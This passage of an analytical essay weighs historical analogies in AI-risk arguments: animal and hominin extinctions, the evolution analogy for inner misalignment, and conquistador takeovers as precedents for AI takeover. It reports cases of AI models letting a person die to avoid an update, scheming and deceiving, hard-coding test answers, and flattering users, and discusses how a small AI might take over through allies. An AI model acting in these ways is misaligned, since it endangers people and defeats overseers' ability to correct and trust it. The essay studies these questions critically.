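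Other published totals differ because they cover different animals and periods. *The evidence is mounting* (Gammelby, 2024), a press article on research by Svenning's team, gives at least 161 mammal species in 50,000 years. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives more than 178 species heavier than 44 kg. The University of Gothenburg's *Humans, not climate, have driven rapidly rising mammal extinction rate* gives 351 mammal species since the start of the Late Pleistocene, 129,000 years ago.

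Extinctions count toward a base rate for displacement only if humans caused them. Svenning and colleagues argue that humans did cause the loss of the large animals and that climate had little influence. Earlier ice ages were as severe or worse but didn't cause comparable losses. The extinctions also began at different times in different places, around 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and they included temperate and tropical species as well as mammoths. However, *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, describes scientific opinion as "deeply divided". It cites a 2018 survey in which ecologists mostly blamed humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists mostly considered the question open.

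If humans caused only half of the 151 extinctions, the rate for large mammals falls from 52% to 26%. That is still high, and it supports the claim of possibility better than the Neanderthals do, because there is a case for human responsibility on several continents. The figure has another weakness as a base rate, since all the extinctions attributed to humans involve the same dominant species. The sample is large enough to show what fraction of large mammals humans drove extinct, but it contains only one observation of what a newly dominant intelligence does.

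### Why some animals survived

The regional pattern is more informative than the total. According to Our World in Data, Africa lost 21% of its large mammal genera, Eurasia 35%, North America 72%, South America 83% and Australia 88%. Humans evolved in Africa and their relatives had long lived in Eurasia, but the large mammals of Australia and the Americas had no earlier contact with either. Freitas-Groff estimates that the sudden arrival of humans made a large species four to six times as likely to die out. He treats this as a historical analogue of a fast AI takeoff, in which machines quickly go from modest to superhuman ability.

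*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who develop alongside AI may find ways to lower the risk, since African animals that evolved alongside humans mostly survived. But those animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, whereas people would have years or decades, although they can change laws and habits much faster than a species can change its instincts. Svenning and colleagues cite emerging evidence that older human relatives were driving large animals extinct in Africa before modern humans spread. If so, the low figure for Africa partly reflects the earlier loss of the most vulnerable species.

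The same post argues that direct competition raises the risk, since the victims were mainly large mammals that would have competed with humans. Their size alone can't establish this, because people also preferred to hunt large mammals, and large mammals breed slowly. The ecological principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two species that live in the same way cannot coexist, would strengthen the pessimists' case, but Freitas-Groff notes that it seems to have little empirical support.

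Steinhardt explains why even good predators seldom drive their prey extinct. Prey evolve defences as predators improve, and when prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. A predator usually causes an extinction only if it has other food and enters a place where the animals haven't adapted to it. Humans met both conditions, because they spread across the world and could live on plants and smaller game while the last mammoths died. Similarly, a disease that kills most of its hosts has nowhere left to spread unless it can also live in another species.

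He concludes that the species doing the damage must not depend on its victim to reproduce. AI systems don't yet meet that condition, because they depend on people to make their chips and run their power stations. They would meet it if machines could do that work, so a pessimist's scenario needs an explanation of how machines become able to do it.

Critics can also object that AI is unlikely to hunt or infect us, so the causes of animal extinctions don't carry over. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting, disease and overharvesting are all instances of a species expanding and using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI could do the same. This reply supports the claim that AI could cause human extinction. It is harder to apply the frequency of animal extinctions to AI on the basis of such a general pattern, because how often disregard leads to extinction depends on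 the means. The regional extinction figures differ fourfold between Africa and Australia, even though humans were the expanding species in both.

### The other humans

The table above and the class that Freitas-Groff counted both leave out the genus *Homo*. One reader who commented on Freitas-Groff's paper thought that other human species were a better comparison for humans facing AI than mammoths or lions, because humans and AI would live in more similar ways and compete more for the same resources.

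He largely agreed and said he had given the species class extra weight for this reason. He had left out other human species because their base rate was too unclear. He defined extinction as dying off rather than merging with a larger population through interbreeding. He thought *Homo sapiens* might have driven the Neanderthals extinct in that sense, and possibly *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from the Indonesian island of Flores, though the evidence for the second was thin. He counted about one species out of roughly 18, or 5.6%, which is close to the arithmetic mean for animals in general.

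A commenter on the palaeontology post mentioned above drew the opposite conclusion from the same genus and its relatives. The commenter wrote that we are the last of perhaps a dozen two-legged, highly social species and that we outcompeted and wiped out all the others, so we will probably suffer the fate of *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* or *Homo habilis* if AI becomes our ecological competitor. But *Ardipithecus* lived more than four million years ago, and *Homo habilis* disappeared over a million years before *Homo sapiens* existed, so our species can't have wiped out either of them. Some early species may also have evolved into later ones, which wouldn't be a catastrophe in the relevant sense.

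The estimates of 5.6% and nearly 100% differ because they include different species in the denominator and count different disappearances as displacement. *Homo sapiens* could not have displaced a species that died out before it appeared, so including such species in the 18 makes displacement look rarer than it was. Researchers might dispute how many other human species were still alive when ours began to spread, but if there were five, the rate is 100% when every disappearance counts, because all five are gone. It is 20% if only the Neanderthals count, and 40% if *Homo floresiensis* does too. Under the dilution account, in which the Neanderthals merged into our own population, the rate could be zero.

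The reader who proposed the class also questioned Freitas-Groff's belief that climate had killed off most of the other human species. Scholars once blamed climate for the megafauna extinctions too, the reader noted, but most have since moved towards blaming people. Freitas-Groff answered that most of the human extinctions happened much earlier, and that he hadn't given much thought to whether the change of opinion about megafauna should apply to them. The other human species are the class that most resembles our situation, but they also provide the fewest cases, and the causes of their extinctions are the least certain. The large mammals can be counted more reliably, though they are less like us.

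Another reader worried that the exercise would create a false sense of security. They argued that AGI could threaten all carbon-based life, for example by removing oxygen from the air to keep its machinery from corroding, and that no animal has ever done anything like that on purpose. This reader rejected the frequency, as the role hypothesis predicts, but did so because they saw AI as a different kind of thing from any species. Someone who believes this can still use animals to show that displacement is possible, but can't object when optimists say that AI is too unlike an animal for the comparison to hold.

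### Steinhardt's count of human catastrophes

Steinhardt also used lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to compile 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of those seventeen have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Among disasters of this size, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the death rate, so one that kills 10% of humanity should happen about once in five centuries, and has about a 5% chance of happening in any 25 years.

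Extending the same rule to the death of everyone would give 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years. Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far, and there is little reason to trust it there. None of the recorded disasters he lists came near killing everyone, and the wars and famines behind the trend leave survivors for reasons that may not apply to extinction. The record of human disasters is also biased by observation selection, because our own extinction would leave nobody to record it. Animal extinctions have the advantage of avoiding this bias, since people are here to dig up the bones.

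Steinhardt looks at what the past drivers had in common, because he doesn't treat the 5% as a forecast for a century that includes AI. He sorts them into three groups: natural events that begin on a large scale, newly arrived organisms that copy themselves, and people who coordinate to seize land or power. He thinks AI shares features with the second and third groups, since AI systems can copy themselves and could learn to coordinate in larger groups than humans can. In AI's favour, he notes that other new technologies haven't caused a catastrophe of this kind and that AI might ease famine and climate change. On balance he expects AI to add another 10% to the 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. The 10% depends on his argument about which features are dangerous, so a reader can reject it and still accept the 5%, which comes from counting past cases.

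He also left open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones extinct, which bears directly on the second species argument. The closest work he found was a 2022 study in which Dembitzer and colleagues claim that the more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the megafauna extinctions. This is evidence about which species survive, and he found no count of how often more intelligent species cause the extinctions.

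## Evolution and what humans came to want

The extinct hominids and large mammals show what a more capable species can do to others, but not why a machine that people designed would want anything harmful to people. Ngo was less confident in that step than in the claim about control. Pessimists support it by pointing to the gap between what natural selection favoured in our ancestors and what humans want.

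Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations. Biologists call an organism's success at passing on its genes its inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts copies passed on by relatives. Yet few people try to maximise their genetic fitness. They want food, sex, friendship, status and often a child or two, and they invented contraception to have sex without having children.

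Training a neural network resembles natural selection in one respect. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the output they want. Then they run gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower the loss. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* grants an "obvious parallel" with evolution before rejecting the comparison. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one, which reads the pixels and chooses the moves. In the evolution of the human brain, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain's processing was the inner one.

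Since selection for one thing produced minds that want other things, gradient descent may produce an AI that wants something other than a low loss. Researchers call this inner misalignment. Russell worries about badly stated objectives, but inner misalignment could happen even if the stated objective were perfect.

The weak form of the argument is only that a training process can fail to instil the goal it rewards, and humans are the possibility proof. The strong form is that we should expect AI training to fail in this way, and badly enough that superintelligent AI would probably be fatal to us. Supporting the strong form requires either evidence of how often training fails this way or a theory of why the human outcome was typical.

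### The strong form

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the strong form of the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Item 16 uses evolution both as a counterexample and in making a forecast. Humans don't pursue genetic fitness, he writes, although selection for it was exact and simple, and this happened "in the only case we know about". He concludes that this refutes every proposal that assumes an AI will perfectly adopt whatever simple concept its developers train it on, and one counterexample is enough to do that. He also makes a forecast, because he sees "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again".

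The theory in items 21 and 22 depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and training corrects whatever produced them. Training doesn't correct a goal in this way as long as the resulting behaviour scores well on the training examples. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why brains that evolved in the ancestral environment could get people to the Moon. He thinks alignment has no such core. A system's abilities should therefore carry over to situations far from its training better than its good intentions do.

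In item 15 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that when farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability, people still behaved roughly as natural selection favoured. They stopped doing so late in that rise, when contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst. If AI followed this pattern, developers would see good behaviour until shortly before their systems became dangerous.

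Yudkowsky thinks the problem is soluble, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His forecast assumes that we have only today's methods and that the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

As a base rate, evolution supports much less than this. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a frequency from a few trials when one knows nothing else, gives

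P(failure next time) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of failures in n trials. One failure in one trial gives two thirds. That would be an alarming chance of misalignment, but it is far from near certainty, so the strong form rests mostly on the theory in items 21 and 22.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book states the strong form of the argument without qualification, claiming that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay against the book by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

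### What the book's supplement says

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more modest account of what evolution shows. They explain that an AI could come to want something other than what its developers rewarded, because many different wants can lead to good performance in training. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks, and any of these would get the barn painted. Early humans likewise reproduced for reasons other than wanting as many offspring as possible. When sperm and egg banks offered people the chance of hundreds of offspring, there was no rush to donate.

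Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offered to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children for a dollar. More than 1,500 people answered, and 48.9% refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30% accepted. The supplement equates the offer with having about 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the equivalent is about 43,478 children, and the refusals are even more striking. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, because Yudkowsky's followers aren't a representative sample and some who accepted may have done so out of altruism.

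All this supports the claim that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal the motive behind it. It doesn't show that the motive is dangerous, since an AI that paints barns might just care about red barns. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, goes further and argues that most possible goals related to playing a role, even a friendly one, would have bad or unsurvivable results if an AI pursued them hard.

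A count of possible goals has the same weakness as Mill's count of shared properties, because the proportion depends on how the goals are divided up. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. Barnett and colleagues parody the reasoning with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous either, they write, yet nobody concludes that the coworker is a poisoner. The parody shows that a count of possible motives isn't enough, but we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about other people. The two sides disagree about whether we know as much about AI systems.

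### Learning within one lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope holds that learning within a person's lifetime is a closer comparison to AI training than evolution is. Natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, by acting on the genome, which affects how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The values themselves formed through experience. Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking, much as experience changes the connections in a brain. On this comparison, training and values look fairly closely linked. For example, someone who grows up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without dogs, however much power they acquire.

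Evolution had almost no chance of making humans want genetic fitness. Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have it and others lack it, and no early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could want it. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a response to a podcast interview, Pope argues that AI systems, by contrast, encounter human values directly in training. Yudkowsky's example in the interview was ice cream, which people crave although evolution never selected for that craving. Pope replies that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so selection couldn't penalise the craving, whereas developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they don't want.

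The two comparisons also differ in their number of cases, since humans evolved once but billions of people have grown up. Yudkowsky anticipated the appeal to more cases in item 15 of MIRI's list. He predicted that readers would give great weight to examples in which no outer optimisation process had been observed to produce a general intelligence, and little weight to the one example in which one had. Each side accuses the other of choosing the wrong reference class, and having more cases doesn't show that a class is the right one.

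A stronger reply is that children acquire human values partly because of what they inherit. A chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't acquire them. Replying to a question on the forum LessWrong, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, as Pope's argument requires. He added that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, thinks learning within a lifetime matters less, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. If that school is right, children come to share human values largely because they inherit human brains, and an AI has no such inheritance.

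Pope's comparison isn't entirely reassuring either. People don't pursue the brain's reward signal for its own sake, and most would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with pleasure but killed a relative. Human learning therefore also gives people goals that differ from what it rewards, though the difference makes sense given their experiences.

Pope also disputes item 15's account of timing. Pessimists use the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden jump in capability that alignment doesn't keep up with. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope argues that the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of what they learn is lost when they die. Once humans could pass knowledge on, their abilities grew far faster than their brains changed. A neural network doesn't lose what it has learned every generation,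 so it can't get the same sudden boost from ending that loss.

*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* draws the opposite conclusion from the analogy. It argues that developers would keep selecting for the same property throughout, so if AI training resembles evolution, AIs should be more likely to do what their developers selected for. MIRI responds with item 10, that nobody can train an AI on the cases that matter most, because a dangerous AI that gets them wrong kills its trainers. Developers can therefore keep selecting for the same property, but only in cases where mistakes are survivable.

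### The narrow genome

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and their essay opens by noting that critics say this work will destroy the world. Their main theoretical objection to the evolution analogy is that selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what an organism learns. Selection can therefore shape motives only coarsely, while gradient descent controls every parameter in the network. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The network's quirks will be hard to predict from the algorithm's training objective, but they argue that this is little evidence about a network that developers train directly on data they have chosen.

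Mechanize Work thinks human upbringing is a closer analogy to AI training than evolution is. People who grow up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will reliably come to think it immoral, so "you do get what you train for". S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a paragraph-by-paragraph reply, answers that cultures have also condemned extramarital sex without preventing it. This is evidence that upbringing doesn't reliably predict behaviour, but it may still predict what people believe is right, since many people who have affairs think they are doing wrong. For an AI with great power, though, how it behaves matters more than what it believes is right.

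Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the difference between genome and network is real, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also part of the supplement, they suspect that it makes matters worse. Looking friendly helped our ancestors, they suggest, and the simplest way for a genome too small to specify elaborate pretence to achieve this was to build people who were genuine friends. This implies that gradient descent, which isn't under the same pressure to be brief, may find other ways to produce friendly behaviour. Their account of how kindness evolved is speculative.

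Item 17 of MIRI's list contains a simpler reply. The loss function measures only what a network does, and nobody has a general method for giving the network a chosen motive. Control over every parameter lets developers fit the training examples very closely, but it doesn't let them identify which of the many settings that fit those examples has the motive they want.

### A critic who accepts the weak form

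The January 2026 LessWrong post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* distinguishes the two forms more explicitly than the other critiques do. Its author agrees that evolution shows a process can select for one criterion and produce something with different goals, but thinks this is about as much as evolution can show, and that people "seem to want to go much further".

The author argues that evolution produces a kind of body and brain, while an AI training run produces one particular AI. Shaping a genome is like choosing a network's architecture and training settings, then letting it learn from whatever it encounters. Trying to control an AI's goals that way would probably fail, but no developer tries to. It may be impossible to specify through genes alone that an organism will reliably want something abstract as an adult, whatever environment it grows up in. If so, evolution's failure to do this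 is very weak evidence about the easier task of training a brain directly.

The post also denies that humans are badly misaligned with selection. It argues that selection favours the spread of heritable traits, not of DNA molecules as such. Otherwise organisms would carry many spare copies of their genome in each cell, which they could do with little burden. It adds that most people want a future with people like themselves in it, and that the drives that look misaligned led to industrial civilisation and a population explosion. One reader objected that nobody could measure whether a stronger drive to reproduce would have led to fewer people. The reader said that the number of children people have can be measured, and judged it "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum".

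In *A lot of people want kids. So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection by pointing out that people compete for sex, fame and power, which are at best rough stand-ins for reproductive success. They expect technology to widen the gap. Another pessimist, replying to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, concedes that calling fitness evolution's objective is "somewhat sloppy shorthand" but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. Someone who commented on the January post thought the underlying argument didn't need evolution at all. In that commenter's view, we can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it, so we can't safely infer how the network will behave in new situations, and evolution is just one piece of evidence for this.

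### Direct evidence and the next war

The post's more general objection is that direct evidence about a case outweighs any reference class. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that the next war will too. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the Russo-Ukrainian war has caused fewer than a million, because almost any evidence about that war counts for more than the base rate for wars. The author accepts that in 2005 a broad analogy such as evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI. But researchers can now train models and see how they behave in situations outside their training, and the author considers even poor evidence of this kind much better than the analogy.

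Bayes' rule shows when this is right:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 95% of wars stay below a million casualties, which gives odds of 19 to 1 that a given war will. If reports from the front are 1,000 times more probable when the toll has passed a million, the odds become 19 to 1,000, and the chance that the toll is still below a million falls to about 2%. With evidence this strong, the reference class hardly matters.

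The main disagreement is over whether friendly chatbots are evidence that training instils the goals developers intend. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current methods do this, and that a model with the intended goals would behave well in 99% of conversations. If a model with unintended goals would behave well in only 5%, a single well-behaved conversation raises the 10% to 69%. If it would behave well in 90%, because training rewarded good behaviour whatever produced it, the figure rises only to 11%. Barnett and colleagues' argument resembles the first case. They point out that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

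The war example is also limited because today's models are like the war already under way, while superintelligence is like the next war. Experiments on today's models are direct evidence about those models, but for superintelligence they are another reference class, though a much closer one than evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how far lessons from current AIs will carry over, and that a new kind of algorithm could make those lessons obsolete. That warning is fair, but it weakens the lesson from evolution at least as much.

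The model evidence that the two sides were arguing over in late 2025 came mostly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose supplement lists these cases among others:

- In an Anthropic test scenario, nine out of ten models from several companies proved willing to let a person die to avoid an update.
- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived more than any model tested before it.
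- Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem.
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.

These examples involve AI itself, so they are better possibility proofs than evolution. They don't show how often AIs behave this way in ordinary use, because the first comes from a hypothetical that researchers constructed and "nine out of ten" is a count of models. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the final Opus 4, though more common than in earlier models. The supplement argues that the list is just what we should expect from AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits human drives better.

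Cheating on coding tests and flattery also fit the evolution argument less well than they seem to. In that argument, training rewards the right thing and the system comes to want something else. But a model that returns the expected answers is doing well on the measure its developers used, and flattery earned ChatGPT its users' approval. The fault may lie in what the companies rewarded, which is closer to the problem Russell describes. S.K. cites Tim Hua's investigation, which found that, as of August 2025, the model least likely to encourage users' delusions was Kimi K2, whose makers had trained it on checkable tasks and self-critique instead of pleasing people. Models differ in many other ways, so one comparison can't prove that this training was the cause. If it was, the finding supports the essay's claim that you get what you train for, but it also shows that companies have been training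 for the wrong things.

### A real disagreement

Confusion about roles explains only a little of this dispute. Some pessimists do fall back on the weak form when criticised, as the role hypothesis predicts. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues complained that people dismiss demonstrations of bad behaviour as artificial, when their purpose is "just to show plausibility not prove it". But Yudkowsky and Soares openly assert the strong form and give a theory to support it, and their critics respond to that claim. The January post accepts the possibility proof but still rejects the forecast. If the two sides had merely misunderstood each other, that concession should have narrowed the dispute.

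The two sides disagree about what kind of process AI training is. Yudkowsky sees natural selection and gradient descent as instances of the same kind of process. Pope sees training as a kind of learning, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares it to the way farmers breed animals. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir offers the evolution of human intelligence as empirical evidence, but his opponent Simplicia had hoped for research on how gradient descent behaves. Defenders of the book reply that logical arguments count even without experiments, especially if the dangerous behaviour won't appear until AI is very capable. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that precede superintelligence, though they don't ask to see an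 unfriendly superintelligence first.

The strong form also assumes that even a near miss would be fatal. The supplement warns in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time needn't be 95% nice, and that a superintelligence with every human value except a taste for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. Carlsmith thinks the worry about alien motives has force, but in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, particularly for AIs of intermediate ability. He argues that an imperfect match is dangerous in a system that pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can, and that developers don't need to build systems like that.

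## Small forces that conquered large societies

A machine with harmful goals would still need a way to overpower people, who own the weapons and factories and could cut off its electricity. When doubters ask how an AI could do that, pessimists often point to the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts and later a co-author of *AI 2027*, made the comparison popular with a blog post. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) tells three stories.

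Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520, but he came back the next year and took the city. Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan the seizure of the main ports around the Indian Ocean, and had largely carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

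Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can "occasionally" conquer large parts of the world, and do it quickly, even when that force:

- starts with a minuscule share of the world's resources and power;
- is better than its opponents at technology, diplomacy and strategy, but not much better;
- knows very little about the place it is invading;
- is divided by infighting.

He infers that a small AI taking over the world in "mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think, but he also writes that the cases don't prove anything about AI. He doesn't say how often such conquests happen, beyond the word "occasionally".

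In a later LessWrong review of his own post, Kokotajlo explained that he was answering many people he respected. They thought an AI would need godlike powers to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He calls their reasoning the China Argument: China is far more capable than any individual person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be more capable than any person by an enormous margin. A single conquest by a much weaker party refutes the general rule behind this argument, so a possibility proof is the right tool.

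The same review also uses the conquests to criticize Carlsmith's estimate that a misaligned AI would have a 40% chance of taking over the world if it had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo implies that this is too low. A counterexample can change such an estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a takeover requires overwhelming strength, and puts the chance of takeover at 10% if it does and 70% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 40%. If they conclude from the conquests that overwhelming strength isn't required, their estimate rises to 70%. But the 70% was their own guess, and they can't tell from three successful conquests whether it was a good one.

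### Who did the fighting

Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he based the post on Wikipedia articles. Several readers told him he had underrated the effect of Old World diseases, to which people in the Americas had no immunity. One was Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay against Yudkowsky and Soares. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three history books.

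Before he read the first of them, a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history, he published his expectations in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* so that he couldn't later bend the facts to fit his view. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. Afterwards he judged he had been right. Cortés had controlled the empire for months before smallpox arrived, and the uprising that expelled him came after his men massacred Aztec nobles. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies.

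This sequence is good evidence that Cortés could seize the emperor without help from disease. It is weaker evidence about the final siege, which came after the epidemic. A chance of more than 10% is also far from showing that disease didn't matter, and Kokotajlo was scoring his own predictions. In Peru, an epidemic was under way before Pizarro reached the emperor, and Kokotajlo accepts that it helped start the civil war that divided the Incas. Albuquerque's case is his best answer to the objection about disease, because plague played no part in the Portuguese conquests.

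A more serious problem is that, by Kokotajlo's own figures, native allies made up about 99% of Cortés's army. He attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and others resented Aztec rule for reasons unrelated to Spain.

Historians have long objected to the popular version of these events. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires very quickly. A Times Higher Education review, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complained that earlier historians had already refuted much of what Restall was attacking. Macmillan's textbook account, *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, attributes the conquests to several factors, including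 the conquistadors' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the two empires.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave four months after the post, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A would-be ruler can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. In his AI scenario, two groups of people go to war, and one of them has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

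| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Target | The whole Aztec empire | The whole Inca empire | Strategic ports |
| Epidemic | During the war | Before and during the invasion | None that mattered |
| Local divisions | Rebellious subjects and neighbours | Civil war | Local conflicts that supplied allies |
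| Technical lead | Steel, horses, guns and ships | Steel, horses and guns | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon |

None of the three cases has everything the argument needs. Albuquerque won with a modest technical lead and no epidemic, but he was only trying to hold ports. Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires, but their opponents had no horses, steel or guns, and disease and political division had weakened them. Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone was enough even in those two conquests. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would probably not have conquered Mexico, and suggests, as a "non-expert guess", that the rest of the explanation is diplomatic and strategic skill the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests.

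The speed of the conquests is also disputed. Pizarro captured the emperor in 1532, but Spain's control of the region wasn't complete until 1572. In between, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. A commenter on *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* argued that the Spaniards achieved nothing like full control at first, and that the Portuguese were very minor players in Asia. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the local people lost any realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences came a century later. That is a sensible standard for AI, since people might keep their jobs and governments for years after losing the ability to reverse a takeover. But it makes a quick conquest hard to identify, because a revolt that failed, like Manco Inca's, may have had a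 realistic chance of succeeding.

The history therefore supports a narrower claim than the post's, that a small group of outsiders can end up ruling a large society if that society is already divided and some of its members will fight on the outsiders' side. That limit offers little reassurance about AI, because today's companies and countries are also rivals, and some might welcome a powerful AI as an ally. The Tlaxcalans' alliance with the Spaniards seemed to serve their own interests until Spain broke its treaties with its native allies and took control of the whole region.

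A skeptic can use Kokotajlo's explanation against him. If experience gave the conquistadors much of their advantage, the societies they conquered lost partly because they knew so little about their invaders. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs could have watched the Spaniards in Spain and the Caribbean for the previous twenty years, they would probably have defeated Cortés and much larger invasions after him. People have years to study AI systems before those systems could take over anything, and no AI has practised conquest. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might make up for the missing experience, but the conquests provide no evidence on this, because he doesn't attribute them to superior intelligence.

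### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking, and argued in the post that three such successes from one small region in one generation couldn't be a coincidence. He had predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar ones, and found Albuquerque's the same morning. He also wrote that the conquistadors didn't have "many failed attempts and a few successes", since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell.

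Albuquerque's success supports the idea that something about Spain and Portugal at the time made conquest easier. But the three successes don't show how often attempts succeeded, because a search for successful conquerors leaves out the failures. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because the event of interest happened in them, as with the collapsed bridges.

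When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. He also vaguely remembered reading that 19 out of 21 attempted conquests in India had succeeded, which would be a usable base rate if the source could be traced.

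A better list exists for one region. The University of West Florida's *The Settlement of Spanish Florida* describes the major European expeditions to what is now the southeastern United States, including those that achieved nothing. Apart from slave raids, scouting voyages along the coast and voyages that supported another expedition, it lists seven Spanish attempts between 1521 and 1565 to settle the region or choose a site for settlement:

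- Juan Ponce de León brought 200 colonists in 1521. The Calusa people drove them off and fatally wounded him.
- Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón brought 600 colonists in 1526. Only a quarter of them got back to the Caribbean.
- Pánfilo de Narváez landed in 1528. Most of his men died, and four survivors reached Mexico City eight years later.
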